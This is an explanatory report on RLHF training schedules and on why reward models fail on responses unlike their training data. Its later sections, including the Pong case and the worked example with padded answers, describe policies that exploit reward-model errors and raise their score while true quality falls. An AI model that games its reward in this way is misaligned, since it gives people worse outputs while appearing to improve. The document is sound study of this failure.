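# Serial and synchronous RLHF, and why reward models fail off-distribution

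## The three steps of RLHF and the orders in which they can run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's comparisons of its outputs. Developers mostly apply it to large language models that can already follow instructions, to make their answers more helpful or less harmful. The method has three steps. First, people pick the outputs they prefer. Second, engineers train another neural network, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score outputs no person has seen. Third, they train the language model to raise that score using reinforcement learning, a family of techniques for adjusting a system so that it earns more of some numerical reward.

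The steps can run at the same time, but with language models they usually run one after another. As a result, the reward model stays fixed during the last step while the language model keeps changing.

### From a choice to a score

In the RLHF Book, an online textbook, Nathan Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run, one or two points to get across, and rest. A programmer would struggle to write a rule that identifies the better response, but a person can simply choose one.

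That choice is a preference label, a judgement of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is best. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to make these judgements and gathered rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. They used the rankings to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They could have asked people to write more example answers instead, but comparing answers is cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

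The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words and word fragments), each given the tokens before it. Two responses sampled from the same policy can differ, so a single model can supply both responses in a comparison. Reinforcement learning starts from the reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers written by people.

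The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y). Engineers usually make it from a copy of a language model, by swapping the final layer, which predicts the next token, for one that produces a single score. But the labellers supplied choices, not scores, so something has to connect the two. The standard connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For responses a and b to the same prompt x, the probability that a labeller picks a over b is

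P(a over b) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and four points 98%. A probability allows for disagreement among labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

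The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

To fit the reward model, they minimised this loss:

loss(r) = −E log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

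In each comparison, a is now the response the labeller preferred, and E is the average over D, the set of labelled comparisons. Suppose the labeller picks the warmer reply to the panicking speaker. If the reward model scores it 2 and the brisk reply 1, this pair adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged. If the scores are reversed, it adds 1.31. Each training step changes the network's weights to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and the push is strongest where the current scores contradict the labeller.

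The loss is averaged only over D, so it compares the reward model's scores with human choices only on responses that people compared. The network will still output a score for a kind of response that nobody labelled, but the accuracy of that score depends on how well the patterns it learned from D generalize.

### The policy's objective

Once the reward model is trained, the policy can be trained without further human labelling. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses that score higher. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, all without human labels.

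The policy does not train on the raw score. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for a response as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The logarithm compares the response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference policy. It is zero if the two are equal and positive if the response has become more likely. The coefficient β sets how many reward points are subtracted for each unit of the logarithm. If a response is now twenty times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points.

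The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses equals the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice, programmers often spread the penalty over the tokens of a response and add the reward model's score once, at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If β = 0, there is no penalty to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model that raise its score. A very high β keeps the policy so close to its starting point that the human feedback has little effect.

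Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of responses, and it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason would not apply if the reward model were reliable everywhere. The penalty gives only partial protection, because a high enough score can outweigh it even when the policy has moved far from the reference policy. It also measures distance from the reference policy, which is the same as distance from the labelled samples only if the reference policy wrote them. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the labelled summaries came from several sources, including the current policy and the people who had written the original posts.

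### Three schedules

Which policy generated the labelled samples depends on when the labelling happens. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran three schedules on the same nine-billion-parameter language model. A large reward model fitted to real human choices provided the labels in place of people. Their definition of each schedule shows which policy's samples are labelled and which reward model is in use at any moment.

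**Serial RLHF** goes through the steps once.

1. The reference policy writes pairs of responses, and labellers compare them.
2. Engineers fit the reward model to all the labels and freeze it.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the frozen reward model until the run ends.

The reference policy generated every labelled sample, and a single reward model scores the policy's responses from the first update to the last. This is harmless at the first update, because the policy is still the reference policy. After a few thousand updates, the same reward model is scoring responses from a policy whose outputs no labeller has seen.

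**Iterated RLHF** repeats the sequence in rounds.

1. The latest policy writes pairs of responses, and labellers compare them.
2. Engineers refit the reward model to all the labels gathered so far and freeze it.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy against this reward model for a set number of updates.
4. The resulting policy goes back to step 1.

The labelled samples now come from several successive policies, the newest of which is the policy from the end of the previous round. The reward model is fitted at the start of each round, so it becomes more out of date as the policy changes, until the next refit. The relabelling interval is the number of policy updates between one collection of labels and the next. Asghari and colleagues began a new round after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons, and each time they retrained both the policy and the reward model from their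 initial weights, using the enlarged set of labels. Other developers continue from the latest policy.

The distinction between serial and iterated RLHF is blurry in practice. Ouyang and colleagues write that their labelling and training steps can be repeated continuously, with new comparisons collected on the best current policy. But most of their comparison data came from the supervised policies and only some from policies trained with PPO, so InstructGPT's data was close to that of a serial run.

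**Synchronous RLHF** keeps all three steps going.

1. The current policy writes responses to a small batch of prompts, and labellers compare them.
2. The reward model takes a small update on the new labels.
3. The policy takes a small update, using scores from the reward model as it now stands.
4. The next batch begins.

The newest labelled samples come from the current policy or the one from a single step earlier, and the reward model that scores the policy has already trained on them. In Asghari and colleagues' version, the policy wrote sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, the simulated labeller compared two random responses to each prompt, and training then updated both the policy and the reward model before the next batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had used much the same arrangement for simulated robots and Atari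 games, before anyone applied it to large language models.

The schedules differ mainly in the relabelling interval, which is the whole run in serial RLHF, a fraction of the run in iterated RLHF, and close to one update in synchronous RLHF.

### What "synchronous" means in systems papers

Researchers name these schedules inconsistently. Asghari and colleagues call the three schedules offline, periodic and online. Stiennon and colleagues use "offline" for repeated rounds of labelling and retraining, which is iterated RLHF. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their three processes "run asynchronously", meaning that none waits for the others to finish. That arrangement is called synchronous in this report.

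Even more confusingly, engineers who build training systems use "synchronous" and "asynchronous" RLHF to describe whether text generation waits for the policy's weight updates. Each update needs responses from the policy, and generating them is slow. In a synchronous system, the processors that generate and the processors that train take turns, so some sit idle. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, put the two jobs on separate processors and ran them at the same time. The drawback is that the policy trains on responses generated by a slightly earlier version of itself.

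To see how much this hurts, they had the policy generate between 1 and 64 mini-batches before it began to update on them. With PPO, quality fell as the number of mini-batches rose, although 2 did about as well as 1. A full asynchronous run on a chatbot with eight billion parameters finished roughly 40% sooner than a synchronous run and matched its final quality, as judged by GPT-4.

In their summarisation experiments, Noukhovitch and colleagues fitted the reward model beforehand and held it fixed. The synchronous and asynchronous runs were therefore both serial RLHF, because all the labels arrived before policy training began. They also describe the usual method as "online", meaning that the policy keeps learning from its own new responses, whether or not people label them.

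More recent work controls the age of samples more finely. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) define a response's staleness as the number of policy versions between the one that generated it and the one being trained on it. They split this staleness into the part that builds up while the response is generated and the part that builds up while it waits in a queue. When they admitted responses up to eight versions old, early progress on mathematics problems slowed more than it did with tighter limits. Their set-up can score responses with a reward model or with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. A verifier doesn't rely on preference labels, which can go out of date.

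The age of a sample and the age of a reward model are separate quantities, so a run can train on fresh samples scored by an outdated reward model. At its 5,000th update, a serial run may be training on responses that the policy wrote one update ago, while the reward model scoring them was trained on text that the policy wrote 5,000 updates ago. Closing that gap requires new labels or some substitute for them, and changing the speed of generation has no effect on it.

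### The problem with running the steps serially

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give the standard statement of the problem in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They write that the three steps can run synchronously, but that developers often run them serially with language models. The reward model will then typically be inaccurate off-distribution, on responses unlike those it was trained on, and that is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

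A network fitted to one kind of text is well known to do worse on another. Casper and colleagues make a stronger claim about the policy, that training steers it towards text the reward model scores unreliably. A policy that merely drifted might end up producing text that the reward model scores accurately or text that it scores inaccurately.

The survey gives no figure for how common serial RLHF is, and its descriptions of the practice are slightly inconsistent. Its introduction to the method describes RLHF as iterative in practice, with the steps repeated or performed synchronously, but its problem statement describes them as often performed serially. InstructGPT would fit either description. The inconsistency barely weakens the argument, because an iterated run also freezes its reward model within each round, so the same mismatch can build up, though over fewer updates.

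Casper and colleagues class the difficulty as tractable, by which they mean that better methods could address it without abandoning RLHF. They write that the usual solution is to obtain fresh preference labels after a certain number of policy updates, and they warn that this number must be chosen carefully.

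## Why the steps came to be run separately

Early RLHF ran labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training at the same time. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players this way in 2017, and found that gathering the labels beforehand made the results clearly worse. By 2020 OpenAI's language-model researchers, Christiano among them, were collecting labels in large batches and training the policy between batches. They switched for practical reasons, mostly to do with software and managing labellers, even though their own experiment had, on balance, favoured fresh labels.

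### Labelling while the agent plays

The 2017 system ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in a game or simulation while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, a program picked pairs of short clips of the policy's behavior and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip. In the third, the reward model trained on the person's choices, and its updated weights went back to the policy's training.

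The loop could keep running because the judgements were quick. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors answered the average question in 3 to 5 seconds. A whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the day of computing cost about $25.

They asked for labels most often at the start. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy, before it had learned anything. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was

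rate(T) = 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

as a fraction of the initial rate. It halves by 2 million frames and falls to a quarter by 6 million. Atari used a similar rule with 5 million in place of 2 million, so the rate fell to a tenth after 45 million frames. The reward model has to be decent from the beginning, because a policy that trains on a bad one may learn something it never unlearns. But it also has to adapt as the policy reaches new situations, so some labels must come later. For the same reason, the Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, which kept the older ones from swamping the new.

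To find out how much the later labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that gathered every label at the beginning. The labels for this test came from a program that chose whichever clip earned more of the task's true reward, so they contained no human error. The results were averaged over five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game.

The version with early labels did poorly. As the policy learned, it visited situations that the early clips had not shown, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long volleys. An untrained Pong player mostly misses the ball, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be "intertwined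 with RL learning rather than provided statically".

This test is probably too pessimistic for language models. The robots and game players began with random behaviour, so their first clips had little in common with competent play. A language model can already write fluent answers when RLHF begins, so labels on those answers should stay relevant for longer.

The 2017 experiments also gave early hints of the problems with relying on people to label during training. Contractors signed up for labelling slots in a spreadsheet, and progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues suspected that uneven labelling had concentrated the labels in a narrow range of situations.

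### The same loop on a language model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the loop to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On two style tasks, it continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. On two summarisation tasks, it summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, or Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR. Labellers saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more responses.

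The policy trained for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response. A formula set how many labels the system needed before episode n could begin:

l(n) = l(0) + (L − l(0)) × (1 − (1 − n/N)²)

Here l(0) is the number of labels collected before policy training, L is the final number and N is the total number of episodes. As in 2017, most of the labelling happens early. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000. Halfway through, n/N is 0.5, the last bracket equals 0.75, and 10,000 + 50,000 × 0.75 = 47,500 labels are due. The total due is 31,875 a quarter of the way through and 56,875 at three quarters, which leaves 3,125 labels for the rest of the run.

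If the labels fell behind l(n), policy training paused until they caught up. To make pauses less likely, the system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers. It trained the reward model once before the first episode and then 19 more times, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, it started afresh from the original language model and trained on all the labels collected so far.

Refits followed the label count, so they became less frequent as labelling slowed. If the refits in the example above happen every 2,500 labels, the first comes after about 51,000 episodes (99 batches of 512) and the last after about 1.55 million. A single frozen reward model then scores the remaining 450,000 or so episodes. The last stretch of the run therefore resembled serial RLHF, even though new labels for the current policy's behaviour kept arriving.

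Ziegler and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which people labeled only the original language model's outputs. Both versions used the same number of labels. Three people then chose between the resulting models' outputs on 1,024 test prompts.

| Task | Labels for each version | Fresh labels preferred | Early labels preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, TL;DR | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
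| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

Fresh labels helped with summaries but made no real difference to style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may be because the style tasks need very little data, since 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. A reward model that can learn to identify cheerful text from so few examples may well still identify it after the policy has changed. A good summary has to be accurate, relevant and complete, so a reward model could more easily score the original policy's summaries correctly but misjudge later ones.

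The summarisation result is less solid than it looks. The paper's introduction gives the preference for fresh labels on TL;DR as 71%, but its results section gives 64%, and the difference isn't explained. With 1,024 test prompts, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of prompts can't account for a lead of 14 or 15 points over an even split, though variation between training runs might. Repeating a run with new human labels is expensive, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that scores on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, vary considerably between runs. Fresh labels raised the average ROUGE score by about 3 points on the news articles, a gain they say could be largely noise, and by only 0.1 on TL;DR.

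Their human evaluations also seem noisy. On TL;DR, people preferred the model trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels should not make a model worse, so a gap of ten points from an even split can probably arise by chance. The advantage of fresh labels is somewhat larger and appears on both datasets, which is decent evidence that they helped but poor evidence of how much.

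### Why the same researchers recommended batches

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they needed fresh labels to get their best summaries, but in the same paper they advised against collecting labels continuously and gave three reasons.

The software for running the steps together was too complicated. Data gathering, reward-model training and policy training ran as one distributed system, so a bug in any of them could break the whole run. The complexity slowed development even when nothing was broken.

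It was also hard to tell why a run was going badly. If the policy's summaries got worse, the cause might be the labels, the reward model or the policy's training, all of which were changing at the same time. The researchers often switched to serial training to investigate, for example by training a reward model by itself, and switched back once they had fixed the problem.

The most serious difficulty was checking the labellers. Scale AI, which supplied the labels, first had a small group of trusted workers answer questions about the original language model's responses. It then mixed the questions on which several of them agreed into its freelancers' work as tests. Freelancers who did badly on these lost access to the task.

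Because labels fed straight into training, the reward model might already have trained on a poor labeller's answers by the time Scale identified that person. The researchers often discovered a general fall in quality only after a run had finished, or well after.

The test questions also became easier to spot. At the start of training, they looked like the real ones because the same model had written the responses in both. As the policy changed, its responses began to look different from those in the test questions. A careless worker could in principle notice this and answer only the test questions carefully. The check on the labellers therefore went out of date, much as a reward model does.

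The labels were rather poor. When two researchers judged the same TL;DR question, they picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time, and random choice would give 25%. Two labellers agreed 46% of the time, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers didn't, such as a preference for summaries that copied whole sentences. These figures come from the paper's appendix and cover only responses from the original language model, so they don't show how well people judged the later policy's responses.

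Speed made all this harder, because Scale had to rework its usual quality systems to return answers fast enough for the training loop. Ziegler and colleagues had expected continuous labelling to be crucial, so they required the same fast turnaround for their serial runs. Using hurried labels for both schedules made the comparison fairer, but it meant the experiment didn't test one of the main advantages of serial RLHF, that labellers can take their time.

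The researchers instead proposed iterated RLHF, which they called batched data collection. Labellers could spend as long on each batch as careful checking required, and engineers could work on the reward model without running everything else. Developers could also use existing statistical methods to choose which samples in a batch were most worth labelling.

Ziegler and colleagues had not tried batched training on their own tasks. They cited a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that batched and continuous training performed similarly. Their proposal still called for fresh labels, collected in batches rather than continuously. A project that follows it becomes serial if it stops after the first batch, which is tempting because each further batch needs more labels and another policy run. The code Ziegler and colleagues released covered only the serial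 case, so anyone who wanted to use it for batched or continuous training had to write the rest.

### A moving reward and slow readers

A reward model that keeps changing also makes reinforcement learning harder. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for settings where the same behaviour earns the same reward throughout training. After the reward model is refit, a response that used to score well may score badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose algorithms that work reasonably well with a changing reward. For the robots, they also had to adjust a bonus for varied behaviour, because the standard settings could leave the policy exploring too little once the reward had shifted.

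With language models, refitting the reward model can also change how much the reward counts against the KL penalty. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and a new reward model fitted from scratch may use a different scale as well. If the scores doubled, the reward would count for twice as much, even if the rankings had not changed. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled each new reward model so that its scores on the original model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This keeps the scores on a steady scale for those responses, but the scale may still change for the current policy's responses.

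PPO also uses a value function, usually a second network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. The algorithm makes a response more likely if it does better than predicted and less likely if it does worse. OpenAI's researchers started the value function from a copy of the reward model for both the 2020 summarisation models and InstructGPT. The value function has to keep adjusting in any run, because the expected reward changes as the policy does. That change is gradual when the reward model is frozen. Refitting the reward model changes the scores all at once, so the value function would still be predicting the old reward model's scores, and the policy would receive misleading updates until the value function caught up. It is unclear how much this affects training in practice, since none of these projects measured it separately.

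Text is also slow to judge. A contractor could compare two clips of a robot in a few seconds, but comparing summaries means reading a post and weighing what each summary leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training data took thousands of labeller hours. Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes for each of the roughly 65,000 comparisons.

At that pace, a continuous loop looks awkward for the earlier example. At the start of the run, l(n) requires one new label for every 20 episodes, so a batch of 512 episodes needs about 26 labels, which take around 50 minutes at two minutes each. Either dozens of people label at the same time, or the policy's training pauses until they finish. Pausing is expensive when it leaves processors idle. Reinforcement learning for Stiennon and colleagues' larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one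 graphics processor running for 320 days. Longer outputs make the problem worse because they take longer to read and label.

### The habit that followed

Stiennon and colleagues took the advice about batches the following year. They sent large batches of comparisons to labellers and retrained their models on all the data collected so far. They also supervised the labellers much more closely. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, then gave new labellers paid training and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to compare labellers' answers, and dismissed the weakest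 performers.

Labellers' standards can gradually shift over a long project. Most batches included comparisons between a summary from the supervised model and one written by a person, as a check for this. The rate at which labellers preferred the model's summary stayed roughly constant.

The labels were much better. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another, whereas in 2019 they had fallen more than 20 points short of that level. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the later project used different questions and offered two options instead of four. The slower schedule made closer supervision possible, but because Stiennon and colleagues introduced batches and closer supervision together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the batches.

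They worked iteratively, training reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and finally 65,000 comparisons. They had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose whatever seemed best at the time. By their own breakdown, a little over a fifth of the final comparisons included at least one summary from a policy trained with PPO. The summaries in the rest came from supervised models, people, and a simpler method that generates many summaries and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

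Those PPO samples meant that the last reward model was trained on some output from heavily trained policies. One of those policies had moved 19 nats from the supervised model, and the smaller of the two final policies moved 18. But two policies equally far from their starting point can still write quite differently, and the final policies were trained against a frozen reward model that had not been trained on any of their output.

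InstructGPT, in 2022, was closer to serial training, with only some of its comparisons coming from PPO policies. The paper doesn't give the proportion. If the split resembled Stiennon and colleagues', the reward model had at least some exposure to the outputs of trained policies, but if there were very few PPO samples, it had hardly more than it would have had in a fully serial run.

The researchers got more out of each reading by having labellers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so 36 of them carry much less information than 36 separate comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning the particular examples too closely and doing worse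 on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in training solved this. Ranking reduces the cost of labelling but doesn't make the labels more recent.

InstructGPT's three numbered steps became the familiar description of RLHF. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, complain that researchers understand the method through the design choices that first made it popular, and that later work mostly adds to those choices. Their complaint is about RLHF in general and the reward model in particular, but it seems to apply to the order of the steps too. Developers who copied the steps also copied their separation, whether or not they faced the problems that had led OpenAI to adopt it.

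### When an AI model does the labelling

Many developers now use a language model instead of a person to choose the better response, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This weakens some of the original reasons for separating the steps, but not others.

The clearest change with AI labellers is faster turnaround. An AI labeller can compare two long answers far faster than a person can read them, and it needs no shifts or scheduling. Asghari and colleagues' simulated labeller could keep up with every batch of their synchronous run. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists continuous feedback as one of the advantages of AI feedback. Liu and colleagues also describe AI feedback as much cheaper than large-scale human annotation, which they call a main limitation of standard RLHF.

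An AI labeller makes quality control easier in one respect, because developers can test it before the run and keep the same version throughout. They don't have to worry about tired workers or about removing a contractor's answers from the data later. But a single labeller also makes the same mistakes every time, and there are no other labellers whose disagreement might reveal them. Liu and colleagues say the central question is how well the AI's choices match human ones and how its biases affect later training. Developers can't fully answer that by testing the labeller on the original policy's responses, because it may be less reliable on the policy's later responses. Scale's test questions had the same weakness in 2019.

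Nearly all the engineering reasons for running the steps separately still apply when an AI does the labelling. A synchronous system still has to coordinate labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training, and it now has another large model to run. A fault in one part can still spoil the others. The reward still shifts each time the reward model is refitted, which is as much of a problem for the reinforcement learning algorithm as before.

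This may be why replacing human labellers with AI did not by itself stop developers from running the steps one after another. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a standard set-up in which an AI model labels samples from the initial policy, and developers then train a reward model on those labels and use it for reinforcement learning. According to the paper, this reward model can go "stale" as the policy changes. Periodically training a new one on the latest policy's samples would help, but the paper calls that time-consuming, even with no human labellers to wait for. It proposes having the AI model score the responses directly instead.

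## Why training moves the policy to where the reward model is wrong

In a serial run, the reward model's error is small on average over the reference policy's responses. Training then makes some kinds of response more common, so a kind that was too rare to affect that average much can dominate the average over the trained policy's responses.

Let r(y) be the reward model's score for a response y, and let u(y) be the true reward, the score that would match people's preferences exactly. The error is r(y) − u(y). On the labelled samples, scoring a response three points too high is as bad as scoring it three points too low, but the two errors affect the policy differently. Training makes underrated good responses rarer, so the policy misses an improvement, and it makes overrated bad responses more common. Errors that cancel out over the reference policy's samples therefore stop cancelling once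 training begins.

### The best policy for a given score

A short derivation shows how strongly training favours overrated responses. Take a single prompt and write ρ(y) for the reference policy's probability of response y. The policy's objective is its average score minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / ρ(y))

Both sums run over all possible responses. Now define a new distribution,

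π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, ρ(y) cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So π\* is the best possible policy, and it has the form Ziegler and colleagues give:

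π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Since the score is the true reward plus the error, the exponential splits in two:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp(error(y)/β)

Without the last factor, this would be the policy trained on the true reward. The last factor shifts probability toward responses the reward model overrates. At β = 0.5, overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by about 7. The multiplier is about 400 for three points and about 163,000 for six.

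*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same relationship to trace how a systematic shift in labellers' judgements could pass through the reward model into the policy. It cautions that nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real RLHF systems, where it also depends on the model and training procedure.

Real training only approaches π\*. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task with a known reward, a classifier's score for how positive a text is. After 2 million episodes, their policies still earned noticeably less reward than the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. PPO also learns only from responses the policy samples. A response with a probability of one in a billion would probably never appear in 2 million episodes, although training might still make it more likely gradually, by first reinforcing milder responses of the same kind.

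### A small example

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of three ways. It gives a brief answer with probability 0.900, a thorough answer with probability 0.099, and a padded (long and repetitive) answer with probability 0.001. The true rewards are 0 for brief, 1 for thorough and −2 for padded. The reward model scores brief and thorough answers correctly but gives padded answers a score of 4.

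Only about one in 1,000 labelled responses is padded. The error on those is 6 points, so the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is 0.001 × 36 = 0.036, which looks excellent. The formula for π\* gives the following results.

| | Reference policy | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | 90.0% | 73.5% | 19.5% |
| Thorough answers | 9.9% | 22.0% | 15.9% |
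| Padded answers | 0.1% | 4.5% | 64.6% |
| Average learned reward | 0.103 | 0.398 | 2.74 |
| Average true reward | 0.097 | 0.131 | −1.13 |
| Mean squared error | 0.036 | 1.61 | 23.3 |

All three columns use the same reward model. At β = 1, the share of thorough answers more than doubles, and true reward rises from 0.097 to 0.131 despite the extra padded answers. At β = 0.5, a padded answer's weight before dividing by Z is 0.001 × e⁸ = 2.98, compared with 0.90 for a brief answer and 0.73 for a thorough one. Padded answers therefore get 65% of the probability, and true reward falls to −1.13.

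PPO would shift toward padded answers gradually. At first, a padded answer appears about once in every two batches of 512 responses. It scores 4 when the average is about 0.1, so the update makes padded answers more likely, and later batches contain more of them. The KL penalty counteracts this shift but is smaller than the gain in reward. At β = 0.5, the trained policy is about 4 nats from the reference policy, which gives a penalty of 2 points, and the policy's learned reward has risen by 2.6.

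Strong optimisation isn't harmful in itself. If the reward model had scored padded answers correctly, training at β = 0.5 would have raised true reward to 0.45.

As β falls, average true reward changes in proportion to the covariance of u and r over the current policy's responses, so it stops rising when that covariance reaches zero. The covariance is positive when higher-scoring responses tend to be better. In the example, it is 0.08 under the reference policy but −0.19 at β = 1. True reward peaks at 0.150, near β = 1.3, and is already falling by β = 1. After the peak, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

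*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports a similar result with Atari games. The researchers froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. The reward model had worked for the original agent, so the new agent presumably reached situations that the original had left behind or never met.

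### How far the error can grow

The example's mean squared error grew about 646-fold, and the probability of a padded answer grew by the same factor. This is a case of a general limit. An average over the trained policy's responses is a reweighted average over the reference policy's:

E_π[error²] = Σ ρ(y) × (π(y)/ρ(y)) × error(y)² ≤ C × E_ρ[error²]

C is the largest value of π(y)/ρ(y). In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use this ratio to define coverage, which is how well the labelled responses cover those a policy produces. Here C is 646, so the limit is 646 × 0.036 = 23.3, which equals the error in the table. The two match because the only error is on the answers whose probability grew most. If some of the error were on other answers, the limit would be higher than the actual error.

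Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version that doesn't depend on a single worst response:

|E_π[r] − E_π[u]| ≤ √(E_ρ[(π/ρ)²]) × √(E_ρ[error²])

For the example at β = 0.5, the right-hand side and the actual gap between learned and true reward are both 3.88. If the prompts also differ from those used in labelling, the bound needs another factor to account for that difference.

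Both bounds assume that ρ gives some probability to every response the trained policy can write. Language models satisfy this because they give every possible text a nonzero probability, though often a tiny one. The bounds also depend on the reward model's error against the true reward on the old samples, and developers can't measure that error from labellers' choices alone.

Lowering β generally makes the ratios more extreme. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses the resulting trade-off for a small two-layer network learning a reward from random inputs. A lower β concentrates the policy on higher rewards but also magnifies the errors left over from fitting the reward model, so only some values of β are safe. The proof is for this simplified setting and doesn't give a value of β to use for a language model.

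The KL penalty doesn't keep C small either, as Song and colleagues point out. Suppose training raises one response's probability from one in 100 million to one in 100. That is a millionfold increase, but it adds only 0.01 × log(1,000,000), or 0.14 nats, to the KL divergence. However, the response is also only 1% of what the policy writes, so the reward model's error on it would have to be very large to matter much.

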